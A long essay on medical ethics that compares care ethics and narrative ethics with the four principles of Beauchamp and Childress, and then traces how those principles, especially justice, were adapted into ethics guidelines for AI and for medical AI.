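Carse objects to the idea that the moral point of view is impartial, meaning that people give no special weight to their own relationships or to anyone else's. She argues that someone so detached often can't see what another person needs. Suppose a man of 74 with failing kidneys refuses dialysis. As a generalized other, he is a competent adult with a right to refuse, and a doctor who simply records his decision has treated him as she would treat anyone. A doctor who takes an interest in him learns that his wife has dementia and that he won't leave her alone for three half-days a week. He might well accept dialysis at home. On Carse's view, the first doctor's detachment left her in no position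 to judge the case.

Carse also denies that people reach moral judgements by deriving them from principles. She uses the instruction to be kind as an example. A woman has just heard that her cancer is back, and she is lying with her face to the wall. It might be kind to sit down beside her, or it might be an intrusion. A hospital could add a rule that staff should sit with patients who have had bad news, but a nurse would still have to see whether this patient wanted company. Some good responses involve no deliberation, as when a nurse looks away from a patient who has just wet himself. Carse still thinks people can use principles to remind themselves of what is at stake and to check the overzealous pursuit of someone else's welfare.

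The third charge concerns emotion, which many moral theorists have treated as a disturbance that reason has to control. Carse thinks people often perceive what matters through their emotions. If a young doctor on a ward round jokes about an old man's hearing aid and the man laughs along, a nurse who knows what humiliation feels like may notice that he is not really amused. Emotion also affects how people act. If the nurse later helps him with the hearing aid while sighing and looking at the clock, she does the right thing in a way that hurts him again. Carse means well-trained emotions, and Held also says people need to reflect on their feelings and educate them. This charge still needs the most caution. As Beauchamp noted, sympathy favours the people we are close to, and a nurse may read one patient's face much better than another's.

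Finally, Carse argues that norms of formal equality and reciprocity fit dependent people badly. She quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who observed that the main modern theories deal with relationships between equals and treat children and sick people as honorary equals. Suppose a woman has had a severe stroke and cannot lift a cup or call out. If the basic duty between equals is not to interfere with each other, staff who leave her alone all afternoon have done nothing wrong. She also cannot return any help they give her. Sharpe connects this with two ideas of moral failure. People with a justice orientation fear interference, such as paternalism or oppression, while people with a care orientation fear abandonment and neglect, which are much greater dangers for this woman.

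The charge about equality applies least to Beauchamp and Childress, because their principle of beneficence requires active help and their fair-opportunity rule can require unequal treatment. Sharpe was mainly criticizing Engelhardt's libertarian medical ethics and a contractarian theory by Veatch. The charge about principles is also weaker than it looks, since Beauchamp agrees with much of it.

Carse anticipated these replies. She agreed that beneficence makes bioethics richer than Kohlberg's idea of justice, but called it an abstract concern for humanity, which differs from compassion for a particular patient. Although teachers of bioethics discuss plenty of cases, she thought they consulted the details only to apply general principles. This fairly describes how some committees work, but it is less fair to Beauchamp and Childress, whose method of reflective equilibrium also uses judgments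 about cases to revise the principles.

### Justifying a rule and deciding what to do

Defenders of impartiality have a better reply, which Carse herself stated in 1991. They distinguish how moral rules are justified from how people who live by those rules deliberate. The rules must be justified impartially, but people need not be impartial in every decision.

Stark's *Abstraction and Justification in Moral Theory* (2010) gives the fullest version. A utilitarian, she points out, can believe that the right act is whichever creates the most happiness without thinking that people should calculate happiness, since they might do more good by following some other rule. Similarly, Rawls asks what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He does not expect citizens to forget who they are when they apply the principles, because they would then lack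 the information they need to apply them well. Stark argues that the philosopher Alison Jaggar confused justifying principles with applying them when she criticised such devices for ignoring individuals. In a note, Stark makes the same complaint about Benhabib.

For example, a hospital could have a rule that every patient has a named nurse, who puts her own patients first. To test the rule impartially, we ask whether people would accept it without knowing which patient they would be. They probably would, since everyone gets somebody who knows them. The nurse can then be partial without ever thinking about the justification. She learns that one of her patients hates being called by his first name, and that another says she is fine when she isn't. The rule allows this special attention and even requires it. A rule requiring doctors to find out why a patient is refusing treatment would pass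 the same test, and would have helped the man who refused dialysis.

Stark also applies the argument to Tronto's own proposal. Tronto proposed replacing the idea that people deserve what they earn with the principle that people are entitled to what they need because they need it, which is also a universal principle. Tronto hoped to support this principle by listening closely to everyone, but Stark doubts that listening would produce it. By Tronto's own account, the work ethic is very widespread in the United States, so many of the people she listened to would presumably defend that ethic.

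In her 1991 paper, Carse concedes that a general requirement to attend to particular people can pass an impartial test, but she denies that the impartial standpoint has any special authority over other standpoints. Impartial principles may help a doctor who wonders what doctors in general owe their patients. But when one patient refuses treatment, the doctor needs to know about that patient, and what she learns may count against the rule itself. Suppose a hospital reassigns its named nurses every month to keep the workload even, and a dying man loses the nurse he has come to trust. His distress, which we discover by attending to him, is a reason to doubt the rule.

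Carse returned to the question in *Impartial Principle and Moral Context* (1998), which examines two ways of making room for care within an impartial theory. One treats impartiality as a constraint on deliberation, the other as a constraint on justification. She conceded that impartiality fits with care better than many care ethicists had acknowledged, but argued that both strategies fail and that the care orientation is still a real challenge.

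The 1991 answer works well against anyone who derives rules from an abstract standpoint and then ignores how they work in particular cases. It is less effective against principlism, because revising a rule that goes wrong in a case is part of reflective equilibrium. Beauchamp and Childress could add an exception for dying patients without much difficulty. Cases are harder when the best impartial rule, with all its exceptions, still goes against a relationship.

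Held describes a father of a young child who is also a teacher with a rare gift for helping troubled children. He works out what impartial rules require, giving proper weight to his own child's interests and to the value of family life, and finds that he should spend more evenings at school. But his relationship with his child gives him a reason to be at home. Defenders of impartiality, such as Stephen Darwall and Brian Barry, tend to answer that a sensible impartial rule would let him go home. Held replies that this changes the example. She thinks the father may rightly choose his child, and that "because this is my child" can be a moral reason without support from a rule that all fathers could follow.

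Many parents will agree with her, but the argument is weaker for doctors and nurses. A GP might be able to see six new patients a week if she cut short her visits to a man she has treated for twenty years. Her bond with him counts for something, but the new patients are also her responsibility, and she has the bond only because a health service employs her to look after whoever needs care. In clinical work, the distinction between justification and deliberation therefore answers most of the objection, provided that someone writes rules that leave room for attention. Hospitals do not always write such rules.

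### Care as part of a clinician's character

Beauchamp and Childress responded to care ethics by including it in their account of moral character. Chandler (2016), in *Reframing the Ethics of Care*, reports that the seventh edition of their textbook classes it as a form of virtue ethics, which judges people by their traits and motives as well as their acts. The traits that matter in close relationships include sympathy, compassion, fidelity and love. On this view, a good nurse needs principles to know what she owes her patients, and virtues to notice what they need and respond well.

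In a passage from the 1989 edition that Carse quotes, Beauchamp and Childress said that most people would think a doctor without compassion deficient, but warned that compassion may also "cloud judgment" and that constant contact with suffering can paralyse a compassionate doctor. Carse did not really disagree, since she thought a good clinician should be able to summon detachment when the patient's welfare depends on it. She also credited Beauchamp and others with shifting the focus of informed consent from what the doctor discloses to what the patient understands. The two sides were closer than their labels suggest, and Beauchamp had commented on a draft of Carse's paper.

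This response almost completely answers the charge about emotion. It also answers much of the charge about principles, because a virtuous clinician has the discernment Carse describes. It does not answer her claim about impartiality, which is still one of Beauchamp and Childress's six conditions for overriding a norm.

Held also objects that virtue ethicists look at the dispositions of individuals, while care ethicists look at relationships. Suppose fourteen patients share one nurse, who is kind, patient and skilful. She has every virtue on the list, but several of the patients still go without help to eat. A care ethicist using Tronto's scheme can immediately identify this as a failure of competence and blame the managers. Beauchamp and Childress can criticise the managers too, but they have to appeal to beneficence and justice, because their account of the nurse's character gives them no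 grounds for the criticism.

Edwards thinks this holds generally. He concludes that care ethics is least plausible where it is distinctive, and that the more plausible versions are neither sufficiently distinct from the four principles nor superior to them. This seems roughly right about what people should finally decide, but care ethicists contribute more at an earlier stage, when people are deciding what to ask. The four principles allow a committee to ask whether the stroke patient can reach her water, but someone who has read Tronto is more likely to raise the question.

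### Objections to care ethics

Caring about someone does not guarantee treating them well. Edwards, developing a point by Peter Allmark, describes a father who, because he cares about his ten-year-old son, wakes him at five every morning for a punishing fitness programme that ends in a cold bath. Care ethicists therefore need a standard that separates good care from bad. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, finds seven candidates in Held's book, including attentiveness, empathy and trustworthiness, but objects that Held does not justify them sufficiently and overlooks competence and respect. The father seems to lack respect for his son. Tronto herself names paternalism as one of the two dangers of care, and Carse wanted the idea of caretaking to include respect for the person.

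The other danger Tronto names is parochialism, or preferring the people who are closest. Edwards imagines a teacher who gives her daughter a higher exam grade than she deserves because the daughter needs it for college. Almost everyone would recognise the complaint of a classmate who got a lower grade for equally good work. In a hospital, the equivalent is a nurse who gets a favourite patient an earlier scan. *Ethical credentials of partiality* offers some defence of partiality. It argues that impartiality is not enough to secure respect for all human beings, since an impartial spectator who wanted to maximise welfare might decide to enslave some of them. It also argues that people who start from partial commitments can find good reasons to develop a concern for everyone. That may be so, but the classmate wants the teacher to mark both exams by the same scheme, which is a more specific demand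 than concern.

Another worry is that praising care without asking who provides it risks making things worse for carers. Women have done most of the unpaid work of caring, and women and members of minority groups do much of the badly paid work in hospitals and nursing homes. Carse answers that good carers also need to look after themselves, which is true but does not address low pay. Diemut Bubeck, whom Held discusses at length, gives a better answer. Carers have limited time and must constantly choose between people who need them, so they already rely on ideas such as equality and minimising harm. Bubeck concludes that considerations of justice arise within the practice of care and also apply to how the work is shared out.

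The most serious objection to care ethics in medicine concerns strangers and scarce resources. Held once worried that the rich might care for the rich and the poor for the poor, leaving the gap between them as wide as ever. When a care programme has too few places, even a nurse who is perfectly attentive to everyone who needs one must turn some of them away. She would learn from attending to them what each stood to lose, but not how to choose among them. Care ethics also has difficulty with patients who never come to the clinic, because they have no relationship with anyone there.

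Tronto accepts that there will always be more need for care than anyone can meet. But she warns against thinking of care as a scarce commodity, because people then assume that the market should distribute it and that more care must mean less of something else. With flexible working hours, for example, people might manage more of both care and paid work. She has a point about time, which managers can often reorganise, but it does not extend to kidneys, since a kidney that goes to one patient is not available to another.

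### Joining care and justice

Nel Noddings, another early care ethicist, wanted care to replace justice as the central idea of morality. Few care ethicists now go that far. Tronto wrote in 1993 that a theory of justice is necessary to distinguish more from less urgent needs, which implies that a nurse may have to leave a patient she knows for a stranger whose need is more urgent. With such a theory, care ethicists can largely answer the charge of favouritism, but they have to use the kind of principle that Gilligan's followers distrusted.

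Held prefers to keep justice and care separate and asks where each should have priority. Justice comes first in a court and care in a family, although judges should be humane and parents should not play favourites. She once considered treating justice as a minimum that everyone must meet, with care as something extra. She gave this up because children also need a minimum of affection, and no right can secure it for them.

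In her later view, Held treats care as the wider framework and places justice within it. Her main argument is that families have often had care without justice, but there could be no justice without care because nobody would survive infancy. This does not prove much, since infants also need food to survive, and that does not make nutrition the framework for ethics. Held adds that care is the more inclusive value, but offers little to persuade a reader who doubts this.

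Her practical suggestions are better than the theory behind them. Someone who has lost a job and needs only money is better off with a payment that arrives by rule than with a social worker who may interfere. Someone with a long illness and a history of neglect needs people who will adapt to her, which equal cheques for everyone in her category won't provide. A hospital could similarly use published rules to decide who gets a scarce treatment and leave staff free to respond to each patient once treatment begins.

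Assessing need belongs partly to each side of that division. A nurse who helps choose patients for the care programme has to find out why one man keeps missing his appointments, which takes patience and requires some trust from him. She then has to compare him with all the other candidates, most of whom she knows much less well.

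## The objection from narrative medicine

If the nurse asks the man why he keeps missing his appointments, he will probably answer with a story. Perhaps his shifts changed in March and he rang to rebook, but nobody rang back, and by the summer he was too embarrassed to come in. Proponents of narrative medicine think clinicians need training to hear such stories well. Some philosophers, who call their position narrative ethics, go further and hold that a patient's life story can justify a decision about his care.

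People often treat narrative medicine and narrative ethics as the same thing, although narrative medicine is much easier to accept. Lagay (2014), in *In the Literature*, discusses a history of both by Howard Brody and Mark Clark. She finds the part about narrative medicine straightforward, since doctors and patients benefit when doctors attend to stories, but warns readers not to expect a simple account of narrative ethics.

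### Listening as a clinical skill

The physician and literary scholar Rita Charon launched narrative medicine as a programme for reforming how doctors practise. Her *Narrative Medicine* (2001) describes a 33-year-old patient with Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, a disabling condition that runs in her family. At a routine visit, the doctor asks about her seven-year-old son, Phillip, who until now has seemed healthy. His feet have started to flop when he runs, and his mother knew what that meant before any test confirmed it. She says the seven healthy years make it harder.

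A note reading "son, 7, weakness in both feet" would be accurate, but it would leave out that the patient had watched the boy every day for signs of the disease, and that her own illness now means something different to her. Charon calls the ability to take in, interpret and act on such stories narrative competence. She argues that it also has practical uses, because a patient who doesn't feel heard may leave out part of the story or never ask the question that frightens her most, and the doctor may then order unfocused tests or miss the diagnosis.

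*Narrative medicine skills bring physicians closer to patients* (I.M. Matters, 2019) reports a lecture in which Charon divided the skill into attention, representation and affiliation. Attention includes noticing the order in which a patient tells things and the images she uses. Representation means putting what was heard into some form, usually writing, and affiliation is the bond that results. Doctors practise by reading literature closely and writing about their patients. *Narrative in medical ethics* (Jones, 1999) lists questions that students learn to ask of a short story and can then ask on a ward, such as whether the narrator is reliable and whose voice is missing.

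None of this conflicts with the four principles, and a doctor who knows about Phillip is better placed to help his mother. But in 2001 Charon presented the benefits of narrative training as hypotheses, writing that doctors with narrative skills may turn out to treat patients more effectively. Later work mostly examines the effects on trainees. *Narrative writing as a strategy for nursing ethics education in Japan* mentions a programme in which medical residents wrote their own narratives and reportedly became more reflective and critical. *The fundamental role of storytelling and practical wisdom*, a qualitative study with no control group, concludes that junior doctors learn to act ethically partly from the stories colleagues tell about difficult cases, both in hallway chats and on formal rounds.

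These findings are encouraging, but they show that residents became more reflective, which is not the outcome Charon predicted. To test her hypothesis, researchers would need to assign some clinicians to narrative training and others to the same hours of ordinary communication teaching, then compare an outcome that matters to patients, such as missed diagnoses. Random assignment would be important because doctors who volunteer for a literature seminar are probably already better listeners.

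Training can also teach the wrong lesson. *Narrative-based learning for person-centred healthcare* describes pilot work in which British social care practitioners assumed that they were meant to settle on a fixed version of a person's life story. A nurse who has written down that a patient is proud and hates hospitals may stop noticing when he changes. *Narrativity and medicine* reports growing doubts about whether narrative competence gives clinicians any privileged access to how patients experience their lives.

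### Stories as reasons

Proponents of narrative ethics disagree about what it involves but, according to Montello in *Narrative Ethics*, agree that it is an alternative way of doing ethics. Jones likewise distinguishes Charon, who uses literary methods to improve the practice of principle-based ethics, from narrative ethicists, who want to replace it.

*Principlism or narrative ethics* (McCarthy, 2003) gives the fullest comparison of principlism and narrative ethics. McCarthy reduces Beauchamp and Childress's approach to three claims and sets out three tenets for what she considers the most defensible form of narrative ethics.

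| | Principlism | Narrative ethics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Basic principles, and the specific rules that derive from them, are central to ethical decisions | Every moral situation is unique, and universal principles cannot fully capture its meaning |
| What justifies a decision | It is consistent with the relevant principles, rules, background theories and particular judgements | It fits the patient's life story or stories |
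| Aim of justification | To make all these elements cohere | To open up dialogue, challenge received views and explore tensions, without necessarily reaching agreement |

*Narrative and Ethics Consultation* (Maitland, 2008) quotes the physician and philosopher Howard Brody as saying that nobody can work out what it means to respect the autonomy of Mr Smith in Room 1303 without a long list of facts about him. Brody thinks we can fully understand some events only as parts of a continuing story, and he wants doctor and patient to write the next part together.

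Maitland, who runs ethics consultations for a group of hospitals, gives an example. A 61-year-old man was unresponsive and on a ventilator after a massive stroke. His doctor wanted to know what to do if he could not breathe without it, and the decision fell to his two children, both in their early twenties. Maitland asked them and two other relatives what he was like. For over an hour they described an adventurous man who hunted, was renovating his house himself and loved his dog. The children then agreed, almost without hesitation, that he would not want aggressive treatment unless he could return to an active life.

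Nobody mentioned a principle. A principlist could fairly say that his relatives were respecting the autonomy of a man who could no longer speak for himself, but the family could not have learned from the principle what he would want.

Narrative ethicists differ over what makes a decision fit a story. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre holds that it must be consistent with the unity of the person's whole life and the deep values of that person's community. Margaret Urban Walker gives more weight to relationships. A care home may be the best clinical choice for a woman, but if her son promised never to send her to one, the broken trust could last longer than her stay. Walker still uses principles to mark out broad areas of value, but she thinks only the histories of the people involved can show who owes what to whom.

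McCarthy initially gives priority to the patient's account, then tests it against other people's stories, documents and what the patient has done. For example, a man may say he has always been independent even though his sister has cooked for him for thirty years. McCarthy calls this process "narrative reflective equilibrium", after the method principlists use to revise their principles.

### The forgetful mourner

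McCarthy tests both approaches on a case that the *Hastings Center Report* published in 1995 as "The forgetful mourner". Mrs C was 86 and had moderate dementia. She had lived with her son Tony until he fell ill, and then moved to a nursing home. Two years later Tony died suddenly. Mrs C went to the funeral, but in the following days and weeks she kept asking how he was.

Dr L, the director of the Alzheimer unit, consulted the staff and decided that they should answer truthfully. Dr L hoped that with persistence Mrs C would come to remember, and the only alternative seemed to be for everyone around her to keep deceiving her. Staff told her the truth at least fifteen times, and each time she grieved as if for the first time. Then a nurse, Ms F, suggested that Mrs C put on the black dress she had worn to the funeral. She did, and it seemed to help. She went on talking about Tony but stopped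 asking how he was.

In McCarthy's account of principlism, the rule "tell the truth" derives from respect for autonomy. Taken alone, the rule would require telling Mrs C the truth on the fifteenth occasion as on the first. But Beauchamp and Childress would weigh it against non-maleficence, which counts against causing such pain. Two of their six conditions for overriding a norm also apply, because after a dozen failures there was little realistic prospect that telling her again would work, and Ms F showed that a morally preferable alternative was available. A careful principlist would therefore have stopped Dr L much earlier. Still, applying the conditions would not have led anyone to the dress, because that required remembering what Mrs C wore to the funeral and guessing that it might mean something to her.

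The journal printed two commentaries. Tony Yang-Lewis defended both Dr L and Ms F. He argued that Mrs C had lost much of her memory but not necessarily her sense of self, that being Tony's mother was an essential part of that self, and that telling her the truth, however painful, acknowledged the relationship. Harry Moody called Dr L's devotion to an abstract principle "fanaticism" and praised Ms F's imagination. He thought Ms F was trying to communicate with Mrs C without deciding the outcome in advance, and that the dress affirmed Mrs C's loss whether or not she came to understand it. But he ended by calling for an ethic that would unite principles with experiment and imagination.

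Moody draws the contrast too sharply. Ms F did not tell Mrs C that Tony was at work. The dress conveyed the same fact as Dr L's words, in a form that Mrs C could apparently retain, so the case does not show that truth-telling was the wrong aim. Yang-Lewis's argument has a different weakness, which is that it makes a better case for telling Mrs C once or twice than for telling her fifteen times. It is also hard to know how much the dress achieved, because Mrs C had already heard the news many times and the repetition may have contributed.

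McCarthy points out that Yang-Lewis's reasons are narrative because they concern Tony's place in his mother's life. Either theory can therefore justify telling Mrs C the truth. McCarthy attributes Dr L's failure to a lack of the moral imagination needed to apply either theory, not to a choice of the wrong one.

### Who wrote the case?

Readers know Mrs C only through a short report, and whoever wrote it decided what to include. McCarthy's retelling includes how many times staff broke the news but not the words they used. If we learned they had done it briskly in a corridor, we might blame their manner and never consider the question about truth.

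In *The Fiction of Bioethics* (1999), the literary scholar Tod Chambers made this point about bioethics in general by examining ethicists' written cases as works of literature. According to Jones's summary, Chambers found that ethicists' first choices of viewpoint and wording lead readers towards conclusions that reflect the ethicists' own theories, even though ethicists tend to treat cases as data for testing a theory. The review *Unmaking the ethics case* (2000) adds that he found linear plots that build to a climax, little interest in character, and a fondness for pairs of opposites such as autonomy and beneficence. If the author of a case has already arranged the facts as a conflict between two principles, principlism will seem to fit.

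Another of Maitland's cases shows how much can depend on how a case is told. An elderly patient, Mrs Smith, is ready to leave hospital. Her doctor and her daughter want her to go to a care facility for rehabilitation, but she insists on going straight home, which the doctor thinks is unsafe. Told this way, the case is a conflict between autonomy and beneficence.

But Mrs Smith has also looked after her husband, who has Parkinson's disease, for more than five years. Maitland asks whether anyone has offered her other options or asked why she is so determined, and whether an old quarrel makes it hard for her daughter to sympathise. If Mrs Smith's main worry is who will look after her husband, finding someone to do it might end the dispute. Both versions are true, but a committee that received only the first would be applying its principles to facts that someone else had chosen. (Developers make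 a similar choice when they pick a model's label.)

Chambers's argument doesn't show that the principles are wrong, and it applies just as much to the cases that narrative ethicists write. Its practical lesson is that a committee should find out who wrote the case and hear from the other people in it before weighing anything.

### "Nice story, but so what?"

The philosopher John Arras gave this title to a 1997 essay, which he revised for *Methods in Bioethics*, a book that Childress helped edit after Arras's death. In the revised version, Arras (2017) asks how telling a story is connected to having good reason to believe that a decision is right, and he finds three answers.

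He readily accepts Charon's view that stories help people apply principles with more sensitivity. He adds that stories also do much to shape the principles themselves, because the cases people consult in reflective equilibrium are stories.

The second answer, from MacIntyre and the theologian Stanley Hauerwas, is that people justify their actions by appealing to a role in their community's founding story. A doctor whose patient asks for a lethal prescription might refuse because doctors since Hippocrates have been healers who do not kill. Arras objects that this doctor also lives in a liberal society, whose story is about individuals winning freedom from traditional constraints, so she has to decide which story to follow. Hauerwas and David Burrell offered criteria for judging stories, including that a good story should keep us from having to resort to violence. Arras replies that the justification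 would then come from the criteria, and that the one about violence looks very much like non-maleficence.

MacIntyre has a better response. He holds that a new story is superior to an older one if it solves problems the older one could not, in terms that the older one's followers can recognise. Arras doubts that this is possible if founding stories shape people's standards of judgement as deeply as MacIntyre believes. The doubt seems overstated. Doctors who once hid cancer diagnoses to protect their patients could come to see, by their own standard of the patient's good, that the secrecy was doing harm. But this kind of progress takes decades, which is too long for a doctor who has to answer her patient now.

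The third answer comes from Arthur Frank, who wrote about his fellow cancer sufferers and wanted ill people to tell their own stories in place of medical accounts of them. Frank was not sure what a false personal account would be, but Arras offered Ronald Reagan as an example. In Arras's view, Reagan was chronically unable to separate fact from fiction about his own life. McCarthy's tests would deal with many false stories but would help less with what Arras calls "bad coherence", where a story hangs together but is morally repugnant. For example, a man who has bullied his wife for forty years might want to go home so that she can nurse him alone, which would fit his life story.

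A narrative ethicist would reply that the wife has a story too, and McCarthy's third tenet requires staff to hear it. But when the two stories conflict, staff need a reason to give the wife's interests as much weight as her husband's, and that reason will look like a principle. Vergara (2018), in *The dramatic essence of the narrative approach*, defends the approach as a guide to decisions but concedes that it has no formal rules for choosing among the thousands of scenes that make up a life. Arras therefore has the stronger argument about justification.

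### Patients who tell their stories well

Relying on stories may also favour patients who are good at telling them. Brody, a supporter of the approach, warned that every narration is partly an exercise of power. Audiences discount some storytellers before they begin, and Maitland observes that in hospitals the doctor's version usually carries the most weight and the patient's often the least. *Clinical Empathy and Narrative Competence* reports that Mitchell, also a supporter, cautioned that not everyone is "naturally narrative" and that stories can conceal as much as they reveal. Being disbelieved may also be a harm in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics and Narrative Ethics* explains that giving people's stories credibility helps to sustain their identities as moral agents.

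Suppose a retired teacher and a man who needs an interpreter both want the last place on a care programme. She explains, in order, how each illness has limited her life. He says that he has had pain for a long time. A nurse with Charon's training should notice his silences and ask him more, which is a strength of that training. But if the nurse runs out of time and chooses the patient she understands better, the teacher gets the place because of an advantage she did nothing to deserve. That choice violates the fair-opportunity rule, and the same problem could arise with AI systems that process patients' words.

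Some injustices do not show up in any one story. Arras notes that feminists collected individual women's experiences but had to connect them before they could criticise society as a whole. Similarly, Obermeyer and colleagues compared groups of patients to discover that the spending-based risk score was higher for white patients than for equally sick Black patients, which no single Black patient could have told them.

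Stories can still help people set priorities. *Medium-Range Narratives as a Complementary Tool to Principle-Based Prioritization in Sweden* considers how a health system should weigh funding for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) treatment against funding for other conditions. It recommends keeping the principles and adding narratives, which would provide personal perspectives and relevant facts that officials might otherwise miss. This seems sensible as long as officials also hear from patients with the competing conditions. Otherwise the best-organised group of patients would have an advantage like the teacher's.

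### Using both

Childress thinks it is a mistake to set stories against principles. Arras cites his essay "Narrative(s) Versus Norm(s): A Misplaced Debate in Bioethics", from Nelson's collection *Stories and Their Limits* (1997), in support of the view that narrative makes the use of principles more sensitive and precise. The cases above suggest that stories and principles depend on each other. Nobody could say what respect for Mr Smith required without knowing his story, and any objection to the bullying husband's plan has to appeal to a norm.

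*Doctor can I buy a new kidney?* concerns a patient who told his kidney specialist that he intended to buy an organ. It uses the four principles to analyse the problem and narrative to look for a solution. Fear of being ill had led the man to deny his disease and avoid check-ups, but once he had to start treatment he kept to it well, with his family's support. He had also asked his doctor's advice, which suggested that he was less determined than he claimed. These details would help the doctor talk to him, but they have no bearing on whether buying a kidney is acceptable. That depends largely on the seller, who doesn't appear in the patient's story.

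In *Re-thinking the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Qualtere-Burcher (2011), an obstetrician with a doctorate in philosophy, treats respect for autonomy as a limit on what doctors may do. He says it describes their relationship with patients no better than the ban on adultery describes marriage. He thinks narrative is a better starting point, but denies that a patient is ever the same as her story, so she can still surprise a doctor who thinks he knows it.

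McCarthy concludes that a good principlist has "narrativist tendencies" and a good narrativist leans towards principlism. She bases this on the skills each approach demands. Principlists need to analyse concepts, apply general rules and weigh arguments, while narrativists need to interpret stories, compare different versions and communicate with patients. Both have to think critically and reflect on their experience, and each needs some of the other's skills to do well.

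This advice to clinicians is hard to fault, but it doesn't answer Arras's question about justification. It also helps the argument that Mrs C's case turned out well. If the dress had not worked, the staff would have had to choose between breaking the news to her again and deceiving her. Presumably Yang-Lewis would have told her and Moody would not have, even if both had known her whole story.

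## How the four principles entered the rules for medical AI

Care ethicists and narrative ethicists criticised the four principles as guides for clinicians. From 2018, people writing rules for AI adopted the same principles and changed some of the wording, with the principle of justice changing most.

### Forty-seven principles become five

By 2018 many organisations had published ethical principles for AI. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six prominent sets, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI and a list from a UK House of Lords committee. It found that the four principles of bioethics covered most of the 47 principles in these sets, and added a fifth, explicability, to cover the rest. A system is explicable if people can understand how it works and establish who is responsible for it.

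None of the six sets was specifically about medicine, so the principles went from medical ethics to AI in general before coming back to medicine as principles for medical AI.

The six sets also gave justice different meanings. In the Montreal Declaration it meant eliminating discrimination, and in the Asilomar Principles it meant sharing the benefits and prosperity from AI. An advisory group to the European Commission wanted equal access to the benefits, warned about biased training data, and wanted to protect "solidarity", including social insurance. Suppose an insurer uses AI to predict each customer's medical costs and sets premiums to match. If the predictions are equally accurate for every ethnic group, the insurer may not be discriminating, but it is undermining the pooling of risk that the advisory group wanted to protect. Floridi and colleagues thought the meanings were broadly similar,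 with subtle distinctions, but whether the insurer's premiums are just depends on which meaning is used.

Floridi and Cowls (2019) were more cautious in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They acknowledged that people often use similar terms to mean different things, and that all six sets of principles came from Western liberal democracies or global initiatives. They also added "avoiding unfairness" to their heading for justice, which had mentioned only prosperity and solidarity.

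### The European and WHO lists

*Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote for the European Commission, included a principle of justice, explained as being fair. In the final version, in April 2019, the group called this principle fairness and dropped beneficence as a separate principle, leaving respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The loss of beneficence is significant for medicine, where Beauchamp and Childress require people to help as well as to avoid harm.

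The group's idea of fairness was still fairly broad. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a commentary on the final guidelines, quotes their statement that fairness has "both a substantive and a procedural dimension". The substantive part includes non-discrimination and equal access. The procedural part means that people can contest a decision and seek redress, which goes beyond applying the same procedure to everyone. A right to appeal helps a patient whom a risk score has passed over, while knowing that the same formula scored everyone else may not.

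The group then turned its principles into requirements for developers. *Fairness, diversity and non-discrimination*, part of the guidelines from the EU-funded project PANELFIT, quotes the requirement that corresponds to fairness, under which developers must involve the people a system affects and ensure equal access and equal treatment. Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, call fairness, justice and equality "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people who agree on them in the abstract may still disagree about what they require.

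The World Health Organization (WHO) brought the principles back to medicine with its 2021 guidance on AI for health. Of its six principles, the nearest to justice is "inclusiveness and equity", which concerns whether people can use and benefit from AI regardless of characteristics such as age, sex, income and ethnicity. This is closer to Beauchamp and Childress's idea of justice than a ban on discrimination would be, because it covers people the technology never reaches.

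### Justice as the absence of bias

Recent writers on clinical AI often narrow the principle of justice further. In *Ethical challenges and evolving strategies in the integration of artificial intelligence*, Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues (2025) begin with both distributive justice and procedural justice, meaning fair decision-making. But the instruction heading their discussion is to eliminate bias embedded in algorithms. As an example, they cite a study in which ChatGPT recommended emergency care to insured patients but referred some uninsured patients with identical symptoms to community clinics.

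Weiner and colleagues also warn that only some hospitals may be able to afford life-saving AI, and they suggest subsidies and open-source systems. Removing bias would not solve this problem, because even an unbiased model doesn't help patients at hospitals that can't afford it.

In *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the ethical issues in 227 papers under the four principles to test how well the principles cover the subject. Justice came up in 136 papers, about as many as each of the other principles. Within justice, 80 papers discussed bias and discrimination and 54 discussed equity and fairness. Gorelik and colleagues also counted accountability and the affordability of care as matters of justice.

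The reviewers report that every issue fitted under at least one principle, and conclude that the four can serve as a foundation for governing AI in healthcare. The fit is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the reviewers started with the four principles as their categories, and almost any issue would fit under categories this broad. Clouser and Gert could accept the result and still call the principles chapter headings. More interestingly, two of the themes, the relationship between patient and clinician and the human side of care, did not fit into general frameworks for responsible AI but did fit under beneficence. Care ethicists accuse principlists of neglecting these matters, so the complaint apparently applies even more to the general AI frameworks.

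Some writers limit justice to the fair distribution of resources. Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, which uses the four principles to evaluate the rules for AI that reads medical images. In their view, accurate diagnosis promotes justice by freeing time for other patients, and a manipulated system violates it by causing unnecessary treatment. When they discuss biased diagnosis, they mostly appeal to beneficence and non-maleficence.

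The choice of meaning has practical consequences. Take the patient with heart failure who cannot get time off work and so runs up small bills. If justice is the absence of bias, a health system has done what it owes him once its model ranks him correctly. Under the fair-opportunity rule, it might also owe him an evening clinic. (Benedetta Giovanola and Simona Tiribelli have proposed a wider account of fairness in healthcare AI that goes beyond bias.)

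### Does explicability belong on the list?

A model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die shows why people wanted a fifth principle. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the hospital's records had died less often because doctors had sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed to stay. Any doctor who saw this rule would reject it, but an opaque model could contain similar rules that nobody sees.

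Critics of the fifth principle agree that explanations matter but think the original four already require them. Frank Ursin and colleagues, writing about radiology, argue that patients need explanations to give informed consent, that doctors need them to avoid harm, and that justice requires that patients can understand and appeal decisions. João Cortese and colleagues add that something people want only because it serves other principles is not itself a principle.

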